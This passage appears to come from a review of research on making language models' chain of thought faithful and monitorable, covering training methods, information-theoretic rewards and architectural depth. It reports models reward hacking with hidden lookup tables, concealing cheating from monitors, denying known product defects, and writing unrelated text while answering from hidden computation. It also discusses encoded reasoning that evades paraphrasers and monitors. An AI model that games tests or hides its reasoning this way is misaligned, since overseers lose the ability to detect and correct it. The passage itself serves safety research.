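The model could therefore work out an easy answer while reading the question, then write a justification that includes it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it is faithful. An unstated factor can also influence the words themselves. If a model diagnosed patients this way, a patient's age could not affect the diagnosis after the reasoning ended, but it could still bias the reasoning. In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiments, most of an attribute's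 influence occurred while the model was writing, so hiding the record from the final step would probably have changed little.

### Accuracy and dependence after training

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column is for a model trained the same way, except that the reader was also given the question.

| Task | Before training, % | Question hidden, % | Question visible, % |
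|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, but nearly all of the drop comes from GSM8K and MMLU. The differences on the other three tasks are within the margin of error. The drop may be largest on MMLU because a short text has to include the relevant parts of the question and its answer options, as well as any reasoning about them.

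The gains over the original model are less impressive than they look. On MMLU, the original scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to fit a usable answer into the space allowed. The method also failed with a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, which reached only 0.5% on the sums.

To measure how much each model depended on the text, the researchers deleted words, replaced characters or cut off one end, then compared how much accuracy each model lost. On ARC-Challenge, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25 points more than the one that could. The extra loss was 11 points on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU. On the sums, the model that could see the question lost slightly more.

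The sums are an exception because neither model could do without the text. Adding fifteen numbers takes more steps than the model can carry out internally, and replacing a fifth of the text's characters eliminated about half the correct answers in both cases. This limit already forced the model to rely on the text, so hiding the question had no further effect. On ARC-Challenge, the bypass mattered because the model could often answer from the question alone.

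However, hiding the question may increase dependence most on tasks where the model can choose its answer first and justify it afterwards. On ARC, cutting off the beginning of the text caused an extra loss of 44 points, while cutting off the end caused only 7. On GSM8K, the end mattered more. The ARC texts may therefore state their answer first and their reasons later, but this is only a guess from the pattern of losses.

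On Wikipedia, the model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote at most 50, and then predicted the article's next 100 tokens from what it had written. It couldn't copy the whole passage into 50 tokens, so it had to select what to keep. For an article about cell death, the trained model wrote a short summary of the science, whereas the original model commented on the article's formal style. The trained model's predictions again depended more on the text it wrote than did those of a model that could see the passage.

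### Can a different reader use the text?

Since the writer and reader share their weights, they could easily use a private code. Viteri and colleagues tested for this by giving Llama's GSM8K texts to other models. As training went on, the texts became more useful for predicting the answer, both to Llama and to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much weaker GPT-2. Texts that Mistral wrote about Wikipedia articles also became more useful to Llama.

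GPT-2 is unlikely to decode an elaborate cipher, so this result is good evidence that the texts don't contain one. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning. One GSM8K text ends with the statement that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest, and a weak model can copy 108 from that sentence without following the subtraction. No one has yet tested whether people can use the texts.

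A stricter safeguard is to put a *paraphraser* between the writer and the reader. This separate model rewrites the text in different words, and the reader receives only the new version. The paraphraser shouldn't have access to the question, because it might repair the reasoning, and the answer would then no longer depend only on the writer's text. If the paraphraser also runs during training, the writer gets no reward for information that rewording destroys.

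Paraphrasing removes information hidden in word choice only to the extent that the new wording is unpredictable. If a paragraph hides 9 bits in nine free choices between two synonyms, a paraphraser that picks each synonym at random removes them all. One that swaps each word with a probability of a quarter leaves about 1.7 bits. One that always swaps leaves all 9, even though it changes all nine words, because the reader can learn to reverse the swap.

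Paraphrasing can't remove a code that depends on meaning. When the agents in the button game have swapped the meanings of their two phrases, changing "push red" to "press the red button" makes no difference, because the executor can still take "red" to mean blue. An agent that reports a particular wrong room whenever its battery is low would also still communicate this, since an accurate paraphrase has to keep the name of the room. Both are cases of *encoded reasoning*, which is reasoning in text whose apparent meaning hides what the model is using it for.

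Rewriting can also damage the reasoning. In the sum above, a paraphraser that changes 66 to 56 makes the final answer wrong. The more exact the reasoning has to be, the less a paraphraser can change to disrupt a hidden message.

### Blocking the shortcut only while the model learns

Hiding the prompt would often be impractical when a model has to edit a long file or follow detailed instructions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) leaves the prompt visible when the model writes and answers, and changes only how the model learns from the result.

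They start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses, a program scores them, and an update adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The researchers tried four changes to the update:

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't read the prompt's tokens |
| Gradient mask | They can read the prompt, but the learning signal can't pass through those connections |
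| CoT Gradient | Only computation at the chain of thought's tokens directly changes the weights |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it becomes less useful |

None of these methods makes the text a bottleneck by construction. Even with the update mask, the model can use the activations at the chain of thought's tokens when it answers, and those activations already contain information from the prompt. That information can therefore reach the answer without appearing in the text. After training, the direct route from prompt to answer is also open, and the hope is that the model has learned not to rely on it.

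The first experiment used arithmetic problems with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included them in its reasoning. All four methods made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also noticeably improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

This measure counts any chain of thought that contains the guessed number, even if the number appears only as the final answer. In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought and measured which change affected the answer more. Under ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain of thought had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

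In the second experiment, the model had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. It could cheat by writing code that looked up each test's expected output in a table. Under every method, the model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones, and cheating became more common.

The methods differed in whether the cheating was visible in the chain of thought. After ordinary training, the model would write about handling empty lists and invalid input, then submit a lookup table it had never mentioned. The gradient mask didn't help. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the chain of thought first. A monitor would catch far more of this cheating, but the training did not make the model cheat less. The results were similar for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

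In the third experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient caused no measurable loss of accuracy on problems without hints compared with ordinary training. Models trained with the two methods followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary training, the model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed, whereas with CoT Gradient it remained about as likely to do so. The researchers couldn't test the two masks at this scale because the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length.

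Jia and colleagues also propose measures that don't require a planted hint. One is *completeness*, which means that once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer. In Markovian training, this is true by construction. For models that can see the prompt, they estimate it by comparing how sensitive the answer is to tokens in the prompt and to tokens in the chain of thought.

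These estimates require careful interpretation. In a comparison of two models, the one that more often acknowledged its hints scored higher on the sensitivity measures. But a measure based on how far the answer shifted when the researchers blocked access to the chain of thought ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### Less computation between words

In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues return to the idea of limiting how much a model can do before it writes. They decide against simply using a smaller model, because they expect it to need too much reinforcement learning to match a larger one. Some work, such as recalling a fact, is also more efficient inside the network than in text.

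Their model decides at every fifth layer whether to stop and produce its next token. An easy token might need only 20 of the 28 layers. An ordinary transformer could use the spare layers to prepare later steps without writing anything down, and stopping early removes that opportunity. The model is first trained to recognize where it can stop without changing its output much, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for stopping even earlier while still getting the answer right.

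The project has reported first-stage results on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 graded the coherence of the model's answers to 50 word problems.

| Setting | Coherence, out of 10 | Tokens that stop early, % | Layers saved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 8.5 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Standard | 7.5 | 47 | 6.4 |
| Aggressive | 1.1 | 59 | 22.4 |

At the standard setting, the model saves fewer than two of its 28 layers per token on average. It can still use all 28 on any token, so its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest hidden run of computation, hasn't changed. The second stage is meant to apply more pressure, but Karthik and colleagues were still developing it and had no results on faithfulness. They also point out that the model might respond by writing filler that gives it more passes to compute in, and they plan to test for this by replacing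 parts of the chain of thought.

### When a narrower route improves accuracy

Restricting what passes between stages can also make a model more accurate. In *Think Through a Bottleneck*, Zhu (2026) tested this on puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Models often fail these puzzles by adding patches for individual examples, much as the code-repair model wrote a table for its tests.

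Zhu's method, *Hourglass reasoning*, splits the work into separate requests with no shared history. In the first, the model describes how to read the examples and makes notes. In the second, it uses both to write a general rule, and the notes are then discarded. In the third, it turns the description and the rule into a program. If the program fails on the examples, the model uses a fourth request to revise the description and the rule, then write a new program from scratch.

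On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, this raised GPT-5.5's score to 60.6%, from 51.9% when the model repeatedly revised its program in the usual way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On a test of hardware design, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.1% to 57.8%, but half of that gain came from first reorganising the specification, since the usual method scored 44.4% when it was given a reorganised specification too.

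Asking the model to write the same description and rule without separating the stages worked much worse. Changing the prompts or the notation made little difference as long as the stages stayed separate. Zhu concludes that the benefit comes from controlling what passes between stages, not from the language the model uses to express the rule.

These results show that forcing reasoning through text need not make a model weaker. A rule has to leave out details specific to individual examples, so discarding detail can help, whereas on MMLU the discarded detail may be part of the question. But every stage of Hourglass reasoning still receives the original examples, so the program can draw on them directly. The results therefore don't show how well the models would do with only the written rule.

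## Training the text to carry information about the output

Anwar and colleagues change the reward so that a model gets a higher reward when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. This leaves the architecture and the prompt unchanged, whereas hiding the prompt and masking connections restrict what the model can use. They developed the idea in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first posted in February 2026, and made it a separate stage of training in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October.

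### What more information can do for a monitor

The quantity they reward is I(O; Z | X), the conditional mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the output O, given the prompt X. A monitor usually cares about one property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats. The February paper compares the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain of thought with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

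0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

For example, if the text carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating (a nat is about 1.44 bits), reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 points, so it does not limit the gain.

Developers often don't know in advance which property will matter. The method therefore rewards information about the whole output, which has two parts:

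I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part is about the property, and the second is about everything else in the output, such as a program's variable names. Training could raise the total by increasing only the second part.

The proofs assume that the monitored property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, so they cover whether the code cheats but not whether the model suspected a test. A further result shows that if training only adds to a chain of thought, no property becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict and at least one becomes easier, though that one may be unimportant, such as the code's variable names. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet this condition.

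Real monitors also make errors that an ideal one wouldn't. A monitor may misjudge which output will follow a given chain of thought (the paper calls this the *information gap*), or it may fail to recognise the property even when it can predict the output (*elicitation error*). A private code creates a large information gap unless the monitor is a copy of the model, which interprets the code in the same way.

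### Scoring one output under several chains

To estimate the information, the model writes a group of n chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

rᵢ = ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln [(1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

The first term uses the probability of the output after its own chain, and the second uses its average probability after all the chains in the group. Both papers divide by the length of the output so that longer outputs don't get larger rewards. The training algorithm already samples several responses to each prompt, so the method has to calculate more probabilities but doesn't have to generate more text.

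Suppose the output is a single token, "red" or "blue", and the group contains two chains, "push red" and "push blue".

| Case | Chance of red after "push red" | Chance of red after "push blue" | Response | Reward, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.9 | 0.1 | "push red", then red | 0.59 |
| Text makes no difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | "push red", then red | 0 |
| Swapped meanings | 0.1 | 0.9 | "push red", then blue | 0.59 |

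In the first row, the average probability of red is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. In the second row, the two probabilities are equal, so the reward is ln 1 = 0. In the third row, the model has swapped the meanings of the phrases. Blue has a probability of 0.9 after "push red" and 0.1 after "push blue", so the reward is again about 0.59.

This reward directly measures how much the output depends on the text, by pairing the same prompt with a different chain and checking how the probability of the output changes. It doesn't measure whether the words keep their ordinary meaning. The estimate is also conservative. Each chain counts towards its own average, so the reward before division by length can't exceed ln n, where n is the number of chains. With the 16 chains in the February experiments, that limit is 2.8 nats, or 4 bits, however much information the text carries.

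### Adding the reward to ordinary training

In the February experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model could earn the task reward by cheating. A second reward encouraged it to write chains of thought in which a monitor found no sign of cheating. The tasks were to solve Python problems, solve hard mathematics problems, and translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The table shows the results at the end of training.

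| Task | Rewards | Cheating, % | Correct, % | Monitor accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task | 96 | 3 | 92 |
| | Task and monitor | 72 | 25 | 28 |
| | Task, monitor and information | 12 | 71 | 89 |
| Mathematics | Task | 99 | 1 | 32 |
| | Task and monitor | 97 | 1 | 6 |
| | Task, monitor and information | 1 | 19 | 94 |
| Lean | Task | 85 | 14 | 16 |
| | Task and monitor | 98 | 1 | 1 |
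| | Task, monitor and information | 26 | 23 | 51 |

In mathematics and Lean, the chain of thought became misleading even without the monitor's reward. The model wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that exploited the faulty check. The monitor's reward made this worse, while the information reward greatly reduced cheating.

Monitor accuracy is weaker evidence that the text itself improved, because a monitor that always reports "no cheating" can score higher than the real one. When the model cheats on only 1% of mathematics problems, such a monitor is right about 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the real monitor. On Lean, it would be right 74% of the time, compared with 51%. The judged coverage of the reasoning is more informative. Adding the information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4 on Python and from 1.0 to 2.5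 on Lean. Coverage barely changed on mathematics, where it was already 3.3. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout.

A fourth experiment gave a smaller model a reason to develop a private code by requiring it to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. In one of the five runs with the information reward, the model gave up on misleading the monitor. In three others, it wrote partly misleading text, sometimes with mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model failed at the equations. The swapped phrases in the table above are therefore a practical concern.

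### Keeping the same meaning for the same text

The October method uses the information reward without a task reward, a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues add two features to it.

The first concentrates training on the least informative chains by capping the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. Roughly the top quarter of chains then receive the same reward, and improving them further adds nothing to it. In every comparison in the compression experiment described below, this gave higher scores than rewarding the average.

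The second feature is a penalty on changes in which outputs follow a given chain. It uses the χ² divergence between the new model's output probabilities, p, and those of the starting model, p₀, for the same prompt and chain:

χ² = Σₒ [p(o) − p₀(o)]² / p₀(o)

Suppose the starting model presses red with probability 0.9 after "push red". If training raises that to 0.95, the divergence is only about 0.03. If training swaps the meanings, so that the probability falls to 0.1, the divergence is 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 7.1. The main experiments set a divergence budget between 0.4 and 1 per output. An automatic controller raises the penalty's weight when the measured divergence is above the budget and lowers it when the divergence is below.

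The model learns from the information reward only through the chain-of-thought tokens, and from the penalty only through the output. In latent language policy terms, training changes the instructor and keeps the executor nearly fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues similarly guarded against semantic drift by retraining speakers with a fixed listener.

The penalty has to compare outputs that follow the same text. An agent that swaps the two phrases can still press each button as often as before, so the swap would not change a penalty based only on the overall mix of outputs.

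Even so, the penalty may not prevent every private code. It preserves whatever meanings the starting model gives its text, including any private code it already has. The budget also limits only the average divergence. If the model swapped the meanings in one chain out of 20, the average would be about 0.36, within a budget of 0.4.

### Recovering from compression

Developers often train models to reason in fewer words because long chains of thought are expensive. Anwar and colleagues did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by penalising long responses to science questions that it could answer correctly. They then applied their method to the compressed model. A language model scored the coverage and legibility of the reasoning from 0 to 4, and the table gives the geometric mean of the two scores. "Worst of four" is the lowest score among four chains for each question.

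| Model | Median length, tokens | Average score | Worst of four | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 3.64 | 50.4 |
| Compressed for 100 steps | 367 | 3.62 | 3.34 | 46.5 |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 261 | 3.48 | 3.14 | 44.3 |
| Compressed for 200 steps, then trained for information | 384 | 3.66 | 3.44 | 46.6 |

The extra training recovered 56% of the loss in the average score and 61% in the worst-of-four score, while keeping 80% of the token savings. With the same settings, it recovered 42% of the average loss on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, and 24% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The abstract's claim of recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates these results.

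Much of the recovery may come from writing longer chains. The model compressed for only 100 steps writes chains about as long as the recovered model's, and its average score is nearly as high. On MMLU-Pro the two models score almost the same, and on AIME the recovered model does slightly worse. The recovered model has a clearer advantage in its worst chains on the science questions, which fits the method's focus on the least informative text.

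### Recovering from pressure to satisfy a monitor

The second starting model had 7 billion parameters and came from the kind of Python training described above. On new problems, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of these. The next table compares recovery with and without the penalty, using a budget of 0.4. *Recall* is the share of cheating programs the monitor flags, and *false positives* are the share of other programs it flags.

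| Model | Cheating, % | Pass all tests, % | Recall, % | False positives, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward only | 10.7 ± 7.5 | 20.7 ± 12.0 | 54.5 ± 4.5 | 20.1 ± 8.5 |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6 ± 2.9 | 48.6 ± 1.6 | 37.4 ± 7.2 | 3.9 ± 0.8 |

The low rate of cheating without the penalty is misleading, because more than two-thirds of the programs written without it failed even the visible tests. With the penalty, nearly half of the programs worked and the monitor raised few false alarms, but it missed most of the remaining cheating.

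The choice of budget also matters. The false positive rate was 14.9% with a budget of 0.5 and 11.8% with a budget of 1. Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 from measurements during training, before they looked at the new problems, so they did not pick it to make the final result look better. But each figure comes from three to five runs, all from the same starting model, and the looser budgets gave erratic results.

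### Did the text disclose the behaviour, or did the behaviour change?

A chain of thought can become more informative about the output in two ways. In *revelation*, the model keeps cheating but starts describing it in the text. In *replacement*, the model writes different reasoning and stops cheating. The information reward does not favor either outcome.

Both happened in the Python experiment, but replacement accounts for much more of the change. Cheating programs fell from 863 to 266 per 1,000 attempts. The monitor flagged about 100 of those 266, compared with about 12 of the original 863.

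Anwar and colleagues also traced where the change in behaviour came from by having one model write the reasoning and another write the code, in all four combinations. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed every test.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Code by the starting model | Code by the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Recovered model | 47.6 | 48.2 |

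Given the recovered model's reasoning, the starting model succeeded about as often before training as the recovered model did after it. The starting model could already write correct code when given suitable reasoning, but it had stopped producing such reasoning. This is strong evidence that the code depends on the text, and it suggests that the penalty worked as intended.

The researchers suggest that replacement was easier because the starting model already associated open reasoning with correct code, and rarely with cheating. If so, the improvement in behaviour comes from earlier training. A model that had learned to cheat openly but never to solve the problem might respond to the same reward with revelation instead.

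This training replaces the original model with a better-behaved one whose text describes its new behaviour. That text may never reveal the reasons for the old behaviour, which is a problem for anyone trying to understand the original model.

### Recovering from training on synthetic documents

Haskins and colleagues found that training documents can teach a model to conceal its reasoning, even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. When its internal records described a product defect, the model denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5% of the denials.

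After recovery with the penalty, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. False positives fell from 9.4% to 0.8%. The model admitted the defect in 74.6% of cases, up from 17.3%. In one example, the model originally reasoned that no public notice mentioned the fault and answered "no". After recovery, it reasoned that the records confirmed the fault and answered "yes", another case of replacement.

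Some of the rise in recall could have come from a change in which questions led to denials. But recall still rose from 38.6% to 92.6% on the questions that led to denials both before and after training, so revelation also played a part.

In this experiment, the model did better without the penalty, eventually admitting every defect. The penalty may have slowed this change by preserving some of the links between reasoning and denial that the starting model had learned. The final denial rate with the penalty also varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 11 points, and the average had been lower 200 steps earlier.

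### Models that had not been degraded

The method may also help with models that nobody has deliberately made harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of requests that might lead to harmful answers. They cut its chains of thought short at many points and had a monitor predict from the partial text whether the eventual response would be safe. A second predictor, called a probe, used the model's internal activations instead. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

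| Requests | Unsafe responses, % | Text monitor, % | Activation probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7 → 19.0 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1 → 22.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9 → 22.8 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

Both predictors improved on all three sets. On SORRY-Bench they improved even though the rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, so a shift in behaviour can't easily explain the whole effect. The probe still did better than the text monitor after training, so the activations seem to contain information about the response that the monitor can't get from the words. But the probe had an advantage because it learned from examples of this model's behaviour and the monitor did not.

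The researchers also tested whether individual passages of reasoning affect the answer. They had the model continue many times from successive points in a chain and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On science questions, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The chains also grew from 71 sentences to 115 on average, which gave them more chances to contain one. The increase was similar for the compressed model, but its influential passages also became more frequent relative to length, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself changed.

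### Information that earns no reward

A model could raise its reward by stating its output in advance. In the February experiments, 53% of the Lean chains contained the complete final answer word for word, compared with none from a model trained on the true reward. The model often seemed to be writing a draft, which it sometimes corrected. Deleting the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points on each of the three tasks, so copying doesn't explain those results. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that predictable answers would earn a reward, the share of its chains that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Repetition raises the reward only if the other chains in the group lead to different answers, since otherwise the output is just as likely without it. A copied answer can help a monitor spot a bad output, but it doesn't explain how the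 model arrived at it.

The coverage and legibility scores have a related weakness, because a fluent rationalisation could score well on both. The scores are a language model's ratings of how complete and readable the reasoning looks, and they don't measure whether the reasoning records what the evaluated model computed.

The reward also doesn't require the text to include the causes of an output. OpenAI likewise focuses on monitorability rather than faithfulness, and monitorable text can still leave out a cause.

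Suppose a prompt contains the hint "the answer is C". Unlike in Markovian training, the model can see the prompt when it answers, and the reward counts only what the chain of thought adds to the prompt. If the hint makes the model answer C with the same probability after every chain, every chain gets zero reward, so the method gives the model no incentive to mention the hint, even though the hint completely determined the answer.

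## GPT-6 Astra and the weakening of chain of thought as a bottleneck

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing about it, because copying an answer takes no reasoning. Harder problems require written reasoning only because a transformer can do a limited amount of computation between tokens, and developers can raise that limit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more than earlier models without writing anything down. Its chain of thought is also harder to monitor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

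### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The number of layers in a model is a crude measure of how much it can compute before it writes, because one layer contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the operations instead, treating the network as a circuit in which each step either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of steps on its longest path. For opaque serial depth, they measure only paths from one readable point to the next, such as from the existing text to the next token.

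Steps that happen at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four products and sets negative results to zero, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output layer multiplies and adds four products, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps and brings the total to 9.

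Strictly speaking, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as its developers built it. Here are their bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

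| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the extra size is in width. Doubling the length of the text also adds little depth, only 16 steps to the 12B model's 8,754.

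The researchers also wrote a program to calculate the bound, though its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less opaque depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, which may explain much of the difference.

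Other changes to the architecture have far larger effects. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each activation vector, and C is the length of the chain of thought. The last column gives a rough count of layers, ignoring the logarithms, for a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) | 60 |
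| The same layers run four times before each token | 4L (log T + log D) | 240 |
| Recurrent connection from each token to the next | (L + T) log D | 1,060 |
| Chain of thought made of vectors, not words | L C (log T + log D) | 60,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between requests | No limit in L, T and D | – |

The second row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the same counting method if the early runs for one token can't read the results of later runs for previous tokens. The fourth row has the same 60,000 layers of computation as an ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens, but none of the intermediate results are readable.

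All of these figures depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. The figures also describe how much hidden sequential computation a design allows, and a trained model may use much less.

### Running the same layers again

The design in the second row is a *looped transformer*, which adds *recurrent depth*. An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once, but a looped one sends the output of a group of layers back through the same group one or more times before it produces a token. The extra passes make the model slower but add no parameters.

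GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, works this way. Z.ai adapted it from an earlier model, GLM-5, with further training. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it runs 28 of GLM-5's layers twice. In the company's own tests, the loops helped most with mathematics, science and long texts, and on several benchmarks the model wrote 10–14% fewer reasoning tokens. Inc. Russia explains this as computation moving from the written chain of thought into the loops. If so, only a small part of it moved, since running 28 more layers per token reduced the number of reasoning tokens by at most 14%.

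OpenAI has been less open about Astra. The system card covers training data and reinforcement learning, but it mentions "architectural changes" without describing them. The claim that Astra is a looped transformer comes from the press. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated it as a rumour a few days after the release. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still wrote "reportedly" in December and cited an article in *The Information*. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture to let models think for longer before each token of the chain of thought. That description would fit either a loop or a model with more layers.

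### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's main tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three kinds:

| Kind | Question for the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did a change to the prompt affect the answer? | The experimenters add a hint |
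| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A proof that works only with certain theorems |
| Outcome property | Does the output have a certain property? | Code that exploits a faulty test |

The score, *g-mean²*, is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that always reports "no cheating" scores zero, even when cheating is rare.

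Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data and the scoring code, so outsiders can run many of the tests.

### Before Astra, models could barely control their reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction for how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

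The scores were low, which OpenAI took as a good sign for monitoring. Press accounts differ on the highest score. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a maximum of about 15.4%. Both maximums are well below most of the scores for controlling the final answer, which The Decoder reports as 37.8–69.3%.

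One failure shows how little control these models had. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but wrote it several times, noted this in its reasoning, and then wrote it four more times.

Larger open models had more control over their chains of thought, while longer reasoning and harder tasks reduced that control. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it by a factor of more than ten, which was reassuring because developers were expanding that kind of training.

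### What changed with Astra

Astra's chain of thought was much more controllable than that of earlier models. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, whereas Astra managed it 60.9% of the time. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported.

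Two examples from the card show that a high score can mean different things for a monitor. In the first, the model had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. Astra did so and reached the correct answer through a valid calculation, which was readable despite the odd capitalization. In the second, the model had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

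A monitor can't learn from the second chain of thought how the model found the answer. The model could write it because the question requires only recall, so it didn't need the text to reach the answer. The CoT-Control score therefore partly reflects no-CoT capability, since a model that can answer without a chain of thought can write anything there. OpenAI found that the score and no-CoT capability had risen together.

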